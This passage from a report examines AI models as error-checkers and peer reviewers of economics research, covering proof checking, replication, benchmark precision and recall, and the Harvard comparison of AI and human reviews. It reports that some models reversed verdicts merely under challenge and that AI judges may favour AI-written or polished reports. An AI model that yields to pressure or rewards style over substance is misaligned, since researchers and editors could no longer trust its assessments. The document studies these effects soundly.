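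## Finding errors that every school would accept

Tests on checkable errors, including invalid steps in proofs, avoid the dispute about method because researchers can check whether the model was right. The results still vary a great deal, depending on whether the model had the code as well as the article, how much a person guided it, and when the model was released.

### How a model looks for errors

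A model that has only the text can compare its parts, and could notice the mismatched percentages in the tariff study and the leap to a national total. Simpler checks can make some of these comparisons. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes one that traced each number in a research report to its source. The check flagged every inconsistency between a report, its results file and its log, but it could not detect a result that was wrong in the same way in all three. A language model flagged 23 of 25 fabricated results of this kind, and gave a sound explanation of the fault in 21 cases.

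A model that can run programs can also use the study's replication package, the code and data that many economics journals require authors to publish. It runs the code and compares the output with the published tables. Much of the effort goes into getting the code to run, because packages differ in software, folder structure and documentation (*Scaling Reproducibility*, 2026).

Rerunning the code exposes a number that someone copied wrongly into the article, but it repeats any mistake in the code itself. To catch that kind of mistake, the model has to compare the code with the article's description of the method. Michael Wiebe's *Can AI do replications?* describes an example from a 2021 paper by Enrico Moretti on whether inventors patent more when they work in larger clusters. Moretti's code calculates the change from one row of data to the next without first sorting the rows by city. If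 a row for Boston with 50 patents came after a row for Austin with 20, the code would record an increase of 30 patents that never happened.

A model can also write its own code without using the original. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents only a paper's original data and a description of its methods. They then compared the agents' results with the published ones cell by cell and traced the discrepancies to their causes.

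A model can read the proofs in economic theory papers line by line, looking for steps that don't follow. It can also translate a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that does this for research on the border of economics and computer science, has found minor bugs, unstated assumptions and true theorems with incorrect proofs. The project's AI agent found new proofs for these theorems, and no mistake so far has invalidated a paper. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real economy, which is what economists of different schools would argue about.

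Finally, a model can build a counterexample, a case in which the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, discusses a proof from a 1992 paper by Narayana Kocherlakota. One step concerns a quantity $a_t$ that changes over time and never settles down. The step is valid only if such a quantity must keep jumping by more than some fixed amount from one date to the next. The sequence $a_t = \sin(\sqrt{t})$ shows that it need not. It swings between −1 and 1 forever, but more and more slowly, because

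$$|a_{t+1} - a_t| \le \sqrt{t+1} - \sqrt{t} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{t+1} + \sqrt{t}}$$

and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. At date 10,000, the largest possible jump is about 0.005. This refutes the step but not the proposition, which Kocherlakota and Toda later proved in another way.

### Why a long list of findings says little

Suppose a paper contains ten real flaws. One model reports 40 flaws, of which 8 are real, and another reports 5, of which 4 are real. Two shares describe how well they did:

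$$\text{share of real flaws found} = \frac{\text{real flaws reported}}{\text{all real flaws in the paper}}$$

$$\text{share of reports that are real} = \frac{\text{real flaws reported}}{\text{all flaws reported}}$$

Researchers call the first share recall and the second precision. The model with the long list has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 20 percent, while the other has a recall of 40 percent and a precision of 80 percent. The long list has eight times as many entries but only twice as many real flaws. At half an hour per entry, checking the long list takes a person 20 hours, and checking the short one takes two and a half. For a worse paper, all 40 entries might be correct. The number of findings alone is therefore not enough to judge either the model or the paper.

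A developer can raise recall just by making a model report more possible errors. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* found that changing the severity threshold for reporting moves recall and false alarms in the same direction, so a recall figure means little without the matching rate of false alarms. Both are hard to measure on published papers, because nobody has a complete list of a paper's flaws to calculate recall from, and counting false alarms requires checking every report.

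### Four theory papers with known errors

Toda, an economist at Emory University, had helped identify or correct an error in each of four published theory papers. In 2026 Toda asked Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to check them. Toda also submitted one paper to Refine, a commercial AI service that looks for errors in research papers and charged 50 dollars per analysis. Toda always began by asking about a particular result, then challenged the reply. The first replies were as follows.

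| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Year of published correction or critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | Endorsed the proof | Endorsed the result | Endorsed the result, but called the proof not fully rigorous | 2026 |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | Endorsed the proof | Called the proof essentially correct, with one unjustified step | Found the error | 2023 |
| Miao and Wang (2018) | Endorsed the claim | Rejected the claim | Rejected the claim | 2025 |
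| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | Endorsed the proof | Endorsed the proof | Found the error | 2020 |

Jean Tirole's paper was the hardest. It has more than 2,000 citations, and its error went uncorrected for four decades. The paper is about bubbles, which are asset prices above the value of the income the assets will yield. Part of one proposition is that, under certain conditions, no equilibrium without a bubble exists. In the proof, Tirole argued that as income from rents becomes negligible, the interest rate must approach the level it would have in an economy with no rents. But he had assumed only local stability, which guarantees that an economy close to its long-run position will return to it. In an economy far from that position, the interest rate could instead rise without limit while capital shrinks to nothing.

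Gemini defended the proof through several rounds of objections and changed its verdict only after Toda uploaded the published correction. Claude agreed after a few challenges that the proof had a gap, but could not construct a counterexample. When Toda supplied the production function from the published correction, Claude produced a numerical example that violated one of Tirole's assumptions. Refine's initial report listed several issues that Toda considered nitpicks. In the chat that followed, Refine agreed that the proof was incomplete and built a counterexample with few hints, though it left out some details.

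ChatGPT 5.5 Pro needed the least help. Toda asked why one quantity's convergence should imply the other's, and the model identified the case the proof doesn't cover. After several more prompts, it produced a counterexample with a complete proof.

Toda writes in the abstract that no model located a true error "without substantial human guidance". That is true for Tirole's paper, but for two of the others, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the error from the first prompt, with no guidance except the name of the proposition to check. Naming the proposition helps when a paper has many, but a user who doesn't suspect an error could get the same effect by asking about each one in turn. For Kocherlakota's paper, the model also proved the original proposition, and Toda thought its proof was more elegant than the published correction.

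The alleged error in the paper by Jianjun Miao and Pengfei Wang is a doubtful example of one that everyone would accept. Toda objects that the paper uses the word "bubble" inconsistently, and that its economic model has no bubbles under the standard definition. The prompt gave that definition and asked whether the economic model met it, which pointed towards the answer. Claude replied that reasonable people in the field disagree about whether the broader notion deserves the name. When Toda and a co-author submitted the same criticism to a journal, some referees dismissed it as semantic, and Miao and Wang published a response. Economists can check whether a model meets a definition, but they may still disagree about whether using a different definition is a mistake.

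Four papers that Toda chose for their known errors cannot give a reliable success rate, and newer models have come out since. Toda concludes that a competent economist with a leading model would probably do better than a typical referee of a theory paper, because few referees read the proofs. None of the ten reviewers and advisers who evaluated Toda's 2019 paper with John Stachurski seems to have read its faulty proof.

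### When the correction may be in the training data

A model trained on a published correction can repeat it without working out the error itself. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the errors at once in two proofs with corrections from 2020 and 2023, but it first endorsed Tirole's proof, which had a correction from May 2026. We would expect this if the model were partly remembering the older corrections, though Tirole's proof may also just be harder to fault.

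Toda turned off ChatGPT's memory and web search for the Tirole experiment, but the correction could still have been in the model's training data, because a working-paper version had been online since July 2025. However, the model initially endorsed the result, and its eventual counterexample used a different production function from the published one, which suggests that it didn't rely on the correction.

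Errors that nobody has written about make a better test, because a model can't copy a correction that nobody has published, although it may have picked up hints from later papers. The mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes an example in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* He had wondered for some time whether a calculation in a 2023 paper he co-wrote was entirely correct, and he asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check the paper. The model found a mistake in the proof of one theorem and explained what the paper had described wrongly. Castillo-Ramirez notes that specialists in mathematics often know about such mistakes without anyone correcting them in public.

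### Coding errors, with and without AI

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and models could find coding errors that the organisers already knew about but had not disclosed. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science study, look for coding errors and propose two further checks of the findings. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not supposed to look at the article, code or data themselves.

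| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Share that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

An error counted as major if it could in principle affect the claims under test, for instance because it changed the main variable. Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, a statistically significant difference, but the difference in minor errors was not significant. The experiment doesn't show why teams with ChatGPT found fewer major errors. They may have spent time writing prompts instead of reading code, or trusted the model's summary of what the code did. Participants received no reward for finding more errors, so some teams may have stopped early.

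The teams in this experiment mainly had GPT-4 and GPT-4o, old models that did not work through long intermediate steps before answering. The AI-led teams also had to pass files and code back and forth by hand. Brodeur and colleagues describe the AI-led results as probably a lower bound on what AI could do.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) listed the kinds of error that can occur in studies of public policies and tested how many such errors various models could find. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, up from around 30 percent for the first models that reasoned at length, about 18 months earlier. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent. The lowest price of finding half the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 over the past year.

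The 99 percent figure comes from a test with one error per paper, and recall falls when a paper contains several, as many real papers probably do. The figure also covers only the kinds of error on the list. The models' stated confidence was too inaccurate to show which papers a person could safely skip. The models also worked alone, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a team of researchers would now find more major errors with a model than without one.

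Wiebe's test is much smaller but shows more clearly what models miss. Wiebe had already found ten problems in Moretti's paper and tested whether AI could find them too. Wiebe gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the paper and code, and asked about each problem separately, pointing to the relevant result without naming the fault. Refine received the paper and code as one document. Wiebe graded the replies out of ten, and six of the problems illustrate the range of grades.

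| Problem | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't sort the data by city | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The code merges files in a way that gives different data on each run | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A regression leaves out the indicators for groups of cluster sizes | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| The code mishandles citation counts in two ways | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| The code fills only part of the gaps in inventors' records | 7 | 2 | 0 |
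| Changing the time unit cannot bring in inventors who never appear in the data | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Average over all ten problems | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

In the text, Moretti describes the outcome as the logarithm of citations. Zero has no logarithm, so the code first adds 0.00001 to every count. Going from no citations to one then raises the outcome by about 11.5, while going from 1 to 100 raises it by only 4.6. According to Wiebe, this reverses the sign of the estimate. GPT-5.2 flagged this problem, but GPT-5.4 did not. Neither model found a second fault, in which two adjustments for the number of co-authors cancel out. Finding it requires checking how another file defines the variables.

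The models did well when the mistake was in a few lines of code, and worse when they had to understand the purpose of an analysis. For example, all three tools missed that one of Moretti's analyses was not a proper event study (a comparison of outcomes before and after a particular event). But they were inconsistent even with simple mistakes. GPT-5.2 missed the omitted indicators in this test, although it had found them earlier. The better of the two GPT grades for each problem averages 7.2, well above either model alone. Repeating a check can therefore help, but *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* found that on ordinary software each repetition also added false alarms.

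Refine's low score is partly due to the test, because Refine isn't designed to evaluate code and users can't direct it to a particular result. Wiebe wrote that only he knew what the problems were, but he had described them in a comment on the paper, and he doesn't say whether the models could have learned from it. The averages come from one paper and one grader, so they are weak evidence of how the tools would compare elsewhere.

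### Flags in thousands of published papers

In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) applied a model to 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals. Their workflow tries to reproduce each article's calculations, then compares the output with the published findings. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles (78 percent) or their appendices. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which does not endorse the results.

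A discrepancy here is a difference between the workflow's result and the published one. The abstract doesn't state how large a difference must be to count, or how many flags a person confirmed, so the 78 percent is the share of articles flagged, not an error rate. Schwartz and colleagues also use reproduction to check whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, which implies that some mismatches could come from errors in the workflow. They are still revising it as they learn from individual cases, and its calculations are less complete for appendices than for the main articles.

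The figure seems hard to reconcile with the 85 percent of results that the Institute for Replication's teams could reproduce in economics and political science. But a high share of flagged articles is compatible with a low rate of error per number. Suppose an article reports 100 numbers and each has a 1.5 percent chance of differing from the workflow's output, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mismatch is

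$$1 - 0.985^{100} \approx 0.78$$

so 78 percent of such articles would receive a flag even though 98.5 percent of their numbers matched.

When the numbers don't match, either the authors or the AI may have made the mistake. Kohler and colleagues had AI agents reproduce 48 social science papers. *The Economist* reported in November 2026 that problems with the AI's work and problems with the human work caused roughly equal shares of the discrepancies, and that the human share was larger with better models (quoted in Tyler Cowen, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, 2026). These agents had to write the analysis from a description, while the workflow of Schwartz and colleagues had the original code, so the split is probably different there. The result still shows why a discrepancy needs an explanation before it counts against a paper.

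The workflow also tested how much results depend on individual data points. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit from the data changed a reported estimate by more than 100 percent. If the original estimate was 2, the new one was below 0 or above 4. Anyone can check this calculation, but economists may disagree about what it implies. An estimate close to zero can double without changing any conclusion, and in some studies one large country or firm should matter a great deal.

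In a separate exercise with *The Economist*, according to Cowen's excerpt, Refine randomly selected 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026, and examined them with several leading AI models. A human reviewer then briefly checked the papers for serious errors. The exercise flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper. One paper in ten contained at least one grave error. The other problems concerned interpretation or inconsistencies between tables and text.

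The estimate of one in ten is more informative than the total because it covers serious errors and a person also looked for them. But it is imprecise. If exactly 10 of the 100 papers had a grave error, the share among all papers of this kind could plausibly be between about 5 and 18 percent, even if every judgement was correct. A quick look may not settle whether an error is grave, and Refine had a commercial interest in the outcome. The thousands of smaller issues are harder to interpret because the excerpt doesn't give the share that proved to be real. Some of the issues of interpretation may also be objections to method.

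Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) reports an earlier figure from Refine's co-founder Ben Golub, who said that even among papers refereed at top journals, Refine was finding problems in at least a third. That figure, the 42 issues per paper and the one paper in ten with a grave error may all be accurate, because each depends on how serious a problem must be to count.

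### How often the reported flaws are real

False alarms matter most when serious errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 papers contain a grave error, and a model catches 9 of them but also wrongly reports a grave error in 9 of the 90 sound papers. Half of its 18 reports are false, even though it judged 90% of the flawed papers and 90% of the sound ones correctly.

Neither Toda nor Wiebe measured how often a model finds fault with a sound proof or a correct regression. Both gave the models material with known problems, which can reveal missed errors but not false alarms. This gap matters especially in Toda's experiment, because several models changed their verdict after a challenge. Without a correct proof for comparison, the experiment can't show whether they responded to the argument or just to being challenged. Wiebe suggests testing models on the correct parts of a paper to see whether they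 report a problem that doesn't exist.

Brodeur and colleagues examined false alarms in an exploratory analysis and found no evidence that teams with AI raised more of them than teams without it. However, many of the AI-led teams reported no errors, so they could not have raised any false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether the findings of Codex 5.5, the best model when they chose it, were valid. They did not report the same check for Codex 5.6 Sol, so we can't tell from these results how many false alarms came with its 99 percent recall.

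An AI examined a few dozen published mathematics papers and flagged mistakes in five. Castillo-Ramirez checked every flag by hand, and all five mistakes were real. This is encouraging, but five flags are too few to establish how often the AI's flags are correct. If only 60 percent of a model's flags were correct, all five would still be correct about 8 percent of the time. Nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

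Even a careful test can count real errors as false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports that the AI found real defects in some test items that were supposed to have none. The defects included a column named differently in a data file and its description, and a report that claimed a run no file had performed. Scoring by the original labels would have penalized the model for these correct findings.

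Some false alarms come from demands that a paper never needed to meet. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, found that an AI checker sometimes flagged differences in convention or a lack of unnecessary generality. A person has to separate these objections from real errors, and may make mistakes too. Some projects give this work to a second AI, as in the audit of research by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that Cowen describes in *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (2026). The second AI can remove many weak findings, but if both AIs treat the same false claim as true, they may accept the same false alarm or miss the same error.

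## AI reviews compared with reports by human referees

Besides pointing out errors, referees comment on a study's design, the literature it overlooks and the clarity of its writing, and they choose what to put first. Researchers who compare whole reports by models and people therefore usually ask somebody which report is better. In 2026, some of these comparisons strongly favoured AI, and a few favoured human referees.

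### The Harvard comparison

The strongest result for AI comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), by Gary King, who directs Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, and Steven Worthington, its director of data science. They used every eligible submission to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives university faculty anonymous reviews of a draft before they send it to a journal. The sample contained 124 manuscripts from 2019 to 2026 and 134 human reviews, because ten manuscripts had two. The manuscripts included statistical studies, mathematical modelling and purely qualitative work.

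The human reviewers worked under much better conditions than ordinary referees. Experts in each field picked them from outside their own institutions. The service paid them well and told them that good reviews would probably lead to more work. They had to read the whole paper, write at least one and a half to two pages, and help the author revise, without considering whether the paper deserved publication. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated the review they received as high or very high in quality. Former editors of major journals told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

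Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice at its highest reasoning setting. The first time, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. The second time, it had a custom prompt and web search, which it used about 12 times per review. According to a Chinese account of the results, Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), the prompt included instructions to start with the two or three most important problems and to leave out courtesies and padding. King and Worthington wrote the prompt before any judging and never adjusted it to the judge's scores.

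The AI judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, chosen so that no model would grade reviews written by a model from the same company. It ranked the two reviews in each pair overall and in up to seven areas. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) lists these as theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. Because AI judges sometimes favour whichever text comes first, GPT-5.5 saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times.

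GPT-5.5 never rated a human review better overall. Sina reports that Claude won every decided comparison on methods, weaknesses and sources, 99 percent on figures and tables, and 92 percent in each of the other three areas. The average rating was 8.7 out of 10 for Claude and 6.0 for the human reviewers. Without web search, Claude won only 62 percent of comparisons on sources.

Three former journal editors then judged ten of the pairs without knowing that a model had written one review in each. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

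King and Worthington tested several other explanations for such a lopsided result. Sina and Dolan describe these checks among others:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reviews were longer | Compare only the 44 pairs of similar length | The AI review won all 44 |
| The judge likes AI prose | Have Claude rewrite all the human reviews in AI style, keeping the arguments | No human review won, and their average rating fell from 5.93 to 5.87 |
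| Weak human reviews lowered the average | Take the best-rated 40 percent of human reviews and the 28 closest pairs | No human review won |
| Claude had seen later versions of the papers | Compare its ratings, without web search, on old and new submissions | 8.2 for papers up to 2022, and 8.1 for papers from 2025 and 2026 |
| One judge had unusual tastes | Let Claude and GPT swap roles as reviewer and judge | The AI reviews won over 90 percent of comparisons with either judge |
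| The judge had not read the manuscript | Give it the manuscript | The AI review won at least 132 of 134 pairs |

The researchers also checked whether the reviews were accurate. A model split the reviews into separate claims about the manuscript and compared each with the text, with the reviewer's identity hidden. It found 152 false claims in 956 checks of the human reviews (15.9 percent) and 57 in 1,039 checks of Claude's (5.5 percent). About 64 percent of the human reviews contained at least one false claim, compared with 37 percent of Claude's. When people rechecked 90 of the model's decisions, they agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly marked Claude's claims as false. When Claude had web search, it cited 651 works with a standard identifier, and all of them existed.

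### What the Harvard judges could see

These results are impressive, and length or style alone can't explain them. But the evidence from the editors is thin. Even if their thirty judgments were independent, they would be compatible with a true preference rate anywhere from about 69 to 96 percent, and they covered only ten papers. According to Sina, the editors also read only the reviews, not the papers. They could tell which review was more specific and better organised, but often not whether its criticisms were right.

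Sina finds it telling that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 in 87 percent of cases and with one another in only 80 percent. However, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review every time, so agreement with it is just the rate at which the editors chose the AI review, and 26 out of 30 is 87 percent. A judge that always picked the AI review without reading anything would have agreed with them equally often. The 80 percent is also less than it seems. If each editor had chosen the AI review at random 87 percent of the time, any two would have agreed in

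$$0.87^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 0.77$$

of cases. The editors agreed that the AI reviews were usually better, but there is little sign that they agreed about the exceptions.

Scoring reviews in seven areas also rewards coverage. The human reviews scored 2.95 out of 10 on figures and tables, partly because many of them didn't mention figures. Suppose one referee of the tariff study spends two pages explaining why a gap between regions can't give a national total. Another makes the same point in one sentence, then comments on the axis labels, the abstract, three missing references and the choice of control variables. The second report covers more areas, but an author who could act on only one report should probably choose the first. King and Worthington's overall ranking avoids some of this problem because it doesn't add up the areas, though a judge could still be impressed by breadth.

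The accuracy check is more valuable than the preferences because it has a right answer. But it counts a claim as false only when the manuscript contradicts it, as when a reviewer complains that the authors ran no robustness checks but section 5 describes some. An objection like "The authors should have used a structural economic model" can't fail the check, whatever its merits, because no passage in the manuscript could contradict it. The check therefore shows that Claude described papers more accurately than the experts did, but not that its objections were better founded. It also covered only the reviews that Claude wrote without web search, whereas the perfect score on sources was for reviews that Claude wrote with web search.

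Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects further objections from people who went through the paper's appendix. They say that nearly all the manuscripts were quantitative, although they were described as wide-ranging. They also say that a language model generated the dimensions on which the judge compared the reviews, that nobody checked these against human-made dimensions, and that there were strong signs the editors weren't specialists in the papers' subjects. Erz still considers the study careful in most respects and thinks models are excellent at reviewing papers.

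King and Worthington are more cautious about policy than their title suggests. They warn of "concerning downsides" in their abstract. They did not measure whether authors who followed the AI reviews wrote better papers, or what would happen if a whole field switched to AI reviewing. As Turner points out, they also say their results don't address the other purpose of peer review, which is to help editors decide what to publish.

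One of their proposals is for journals to publish an official prompt. Authors would run it and submit the resulting review with a letter about any remaining disagreements. In Turner's description, the editor would also have a second AI review from a private prompt, call in human reviewers for hard cases, and make the final decision. The letter could be especially useful in a method dispute, because authors could explain that an objection depends on another school's standards. But authors would have a reason to revise until the AI review contained no objections. If the model's reviews favoured one school, its standards would shape papers before any editor saw them. Dolan raises the related worry that widespread reliance on AI reviews could make scientific thinking more uniform.

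### Economists judging reports on their own papers

The authors in King and Worthington's study rated only the human reviews, so they never chose between a person's review and a model's. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment, whose plan the researchers filed in advance. It involved 44 meta-analyses in economics, each of which combines the estimates from many earlier studies of one question. The researchers asked each paper's authors to rank three AI reports on it by how useful they were for improving the paper. The authors didn't know which system had written which report, and all the reports had the same length and template.

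A leading model wrote one report in a single pass. The other two came from mad-research and paper-workshop, tools built by Havranek and Irsova in which several AI agents debate a paper before the final report. Havranek and Irsova expected their tools to rank higher, but the authors preferred the single pass. On average, they ranked it 0.66 places above mad-research (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95), although paper-workshop had processed about thirty times as much text.

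Some of the authors also remembered the report they had received from a journal's referee. They usually ranked it first and never last. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the real journal report last.

Both this ranking and the Harvard one are hard to interpret, though they seem to contradict each other directly. The authors were recalling a report that they had probably already acted on. They had reasons to remember it favorably, since it may have improved the paper and the review process ended in publication. The AI judges may have undervalued the human reports, because a referee's complaint about an early draft can look mistaken or irrelevant beside the finished paper when the authors have fixed the problem. A cleaner test would give authors human and AI reports on an unpublished draft at the same time, without revealing who wrote each one.

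The AI judges' verdicts on the three AI reports are more informative, because those reports all concerned the same finished paper. Gemini, the only judge whose model family had written none of them, would have ranked paper-workshop first, whereas the authors preferred the single pass. Using a judge from another company, as King and Worthington also did, prevents a model from favouring its own family but doesn't guarantee that its rankings will match authors' preferences. Perhaps models rate reports from a long debate highly because they look thorough, while authors care about which two or three comments they can use.

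However, usefulness to the author is an awkward standard in a method dispute. Someone who has spent two years on a meta-analysis can't do much with the objection that the underlying studies are too different to combine, and would reasonably call it useless even if it were correct. Havranek and Irsova claim only to have measured perceived usefulness for finished papers, and they treat whether AI should referee papers as a separate question.

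### Predicting publication in finance and accounting

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) compared AI reviews with publication outcomes rather than preferences. The researchers had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, referee papers from the 2024 meetings of the American Finance Association and the finance programmes of the National Bureau of Economic Research, then checked which ones the three leading finance journals published within two years. The model was probably not relying on memorised outcomes, because its training data ended before the meetings and it gave a "don't know" answer for 90 percent of the papers when asked about their fate.

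The prompt was three sentences long, to imitate a referee who puts no special effort into writing one. It asked for a report, a recommendation and an overall score out of 100. It also asked for scores out of 10 for originality (whether the paper has a new idea, dataset or design), significance (how important the question and contribution are), correctness (whether the analysis, design, logic and interpretation are convincing) and exposition (how clearly the paper is written). Lu and colleagues ran the prompt four times per paper and averaged the scores.

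The main estimate uses 276 papers, of which 6.5 percent reached a leading journal. The model's overall scores averaged 81.9, with a standard deviation of only 2.4. Even so, a paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 2.9 percentage points more likely to reach one of these journals, a relative increase of 44 percent. This estimate controls for the authors' schools, publication records and editorial positions.

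Only the correctness and exposition scores predicted publication, not those for originality and significance. Lu and colleagues then gave the model a guide for referees that stresses importance, but this didn't help, and the overall score stopped predicting publication. They found much the same pattern in 41 accounting papers, and again with GPT-5. They conclude that models can check whether research is right but not whether it matters, so journals should use models for technical checks and have people judge a paper's contribution.

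The first half of that conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because publication doesn't show that a paper is right. A correctness score could predict publication because the model noticed errors, because it had learned which research designs finance editors find convincing, or because clear writing made the analysis look sounder. The previous section's tests with known errors are better evidence that models can check research.

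The second half is uncertain for a different reason. If 6.5 percent of 276 papers reached a leading journal, that is only about 18 papers, so the study could easily have missed a modest ability to recognise important work. Still, the result fits with models' poor performance at choosing between research proposals. Human referees aren't good at recognising importance either, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

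Originality and significance may also depend more on a field's tastes than correctness does, though in macroeconomics correctness depends on them too. Under the prompt's definition of correctness, a model could mark a paper down for an arithmetic error, for a conclusion that doesn't follow, or simply for using DSGE models, and the score wouldn't show which was the reason.

### Two medical journals

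King and Worthington cite two earlier comparisons that reached opposite conclusions. In the first, Rajakumar and colleagues compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. King and Worthington report that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points.

The second study, *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), used 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, half of them accepted and half rejected. It compared the 77 human reviews of these manuscripts with new ones by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

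The study's main outcome was agreement with the journal's final decision. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Matsubara 2026), a letter replying to the study, gives the rates as 67.5 percent for the AI reviews and 71.9 percent for the human ones. Half the papers were accepted, so guessing would have matched about 50 percent of the decisions. The comparison also favours the human reviewers, because their reviews presumably influenced the editors' decisions. Matsubara objects that acceptance is a poor measure of a paper's value. A journal in the third quarter of the rankings rejected one of Matsubara's own papers, and one in the top quarter then accepted it after minor formatting changes.

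The two studies don't really contradict each other, because one looked at the points that reviewers raised and the other at editors' ratings and decisions. A report can contain fewer distinct points and still get higher marks for tone, structure and clarity. The models may also have differed in ability. Clinical journals are a limited guide to economics, because medical researchers can often run a randomised trial and broadly agree that a good one is strong evidence.

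### Why a preferred report can be wrong

Someone comparing two reports can be influenced by features that have little to do with whether the criticisms are right. Length is the simplest example. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026) lists the known biases of AI judges as including preferences for longer answers, for answers in a particular position, and for the judge's own writing. King and Worthington controlled for length, as did Havranek and Irsova. But one of two equally long reports can still make more separate points, and a judge may take the higher number as a sign of quality.

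A polished report may win over a judge by its style alone, or its fluency may hide a weak argument, like the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia that fooled Claude Opus 4. King and Worthington's rewriting test makes it unlikely that AI reports won the comparisons on style alone. But the test left the arguments unchanged, so it can't show whether the judge had noticed bad ones.

A polished manuscript can also get a better review than it deserves. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) describes an experiment by Baumann and colleagues with 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. AI reviewers gave higher scores after an automated, mostly stylistic rewrite that added no new experiments. If the same happens in economics, an author could get a better AI review of the tariff study by rewriting the introduction without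 changing the figure of 120,000 jobs.

Courtesy is harder to separate from quality, because authors benefit from constructive comments. But models have often been so lenient that their verdicts were nearly useless. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, a study of 300 ophthalmology manuscripts, human reviewers recommended rejection in 73 percent of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini each did so in 2 percent. Those were older models, and a prompt that tells the model to be strict may reduce the problem. The rapidPeer guidelines largely avoided the problem by telling reviewers not to focus on whether a paper was fit to publish, but journal editors also need that judgment.

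AI judges may also favour AI reports because the models that judge and the models that write have learned similar ideas of what a good report looks like. Models from different companies train on much of the same text, and developers adjust them in similar ways. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study consistent with this explanation, in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Havranek and Irsova's debating agents similarly failed to produce more useful reports.

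Wei and colleagues also found that all eight reviews together missed between 33 and 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Asking a judge which report is better wouldn't reveal these omissions, because the better report may still omit something important that the worse one includes. The figure is also biased, because it uses the human list as the standard and leaves out problems that only the models noticed. Some of the human complaints may also have been wrong.

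Judging each criticism separately is a better approach, and *CMU Paper Reviewer* had expert scientists do this. When they judged the full reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best-rated human reviewer on 48.6 percent of papers. That is a good result for the model, but far short of the clean sweep at Harvard. The difference could come from the older model, the comparison with the best-rated human reviewer, or the closer inspection of each point.

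The same project also illustrates the trade-off between precision and recall. On a test with 78 papers, its own system made 4.7 criticisms per paper, and 95.5 percent of them met the test's standard. A rival system, OpenAIReview, made 18.6 per paper, and 57.6 percent of them met it. OpenAIReview therefore made about 10.7 good criticisms per paper and the project's system about 4.5, though an editor might still prefer the more precise system.

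### Comparing reviewers from rival schools

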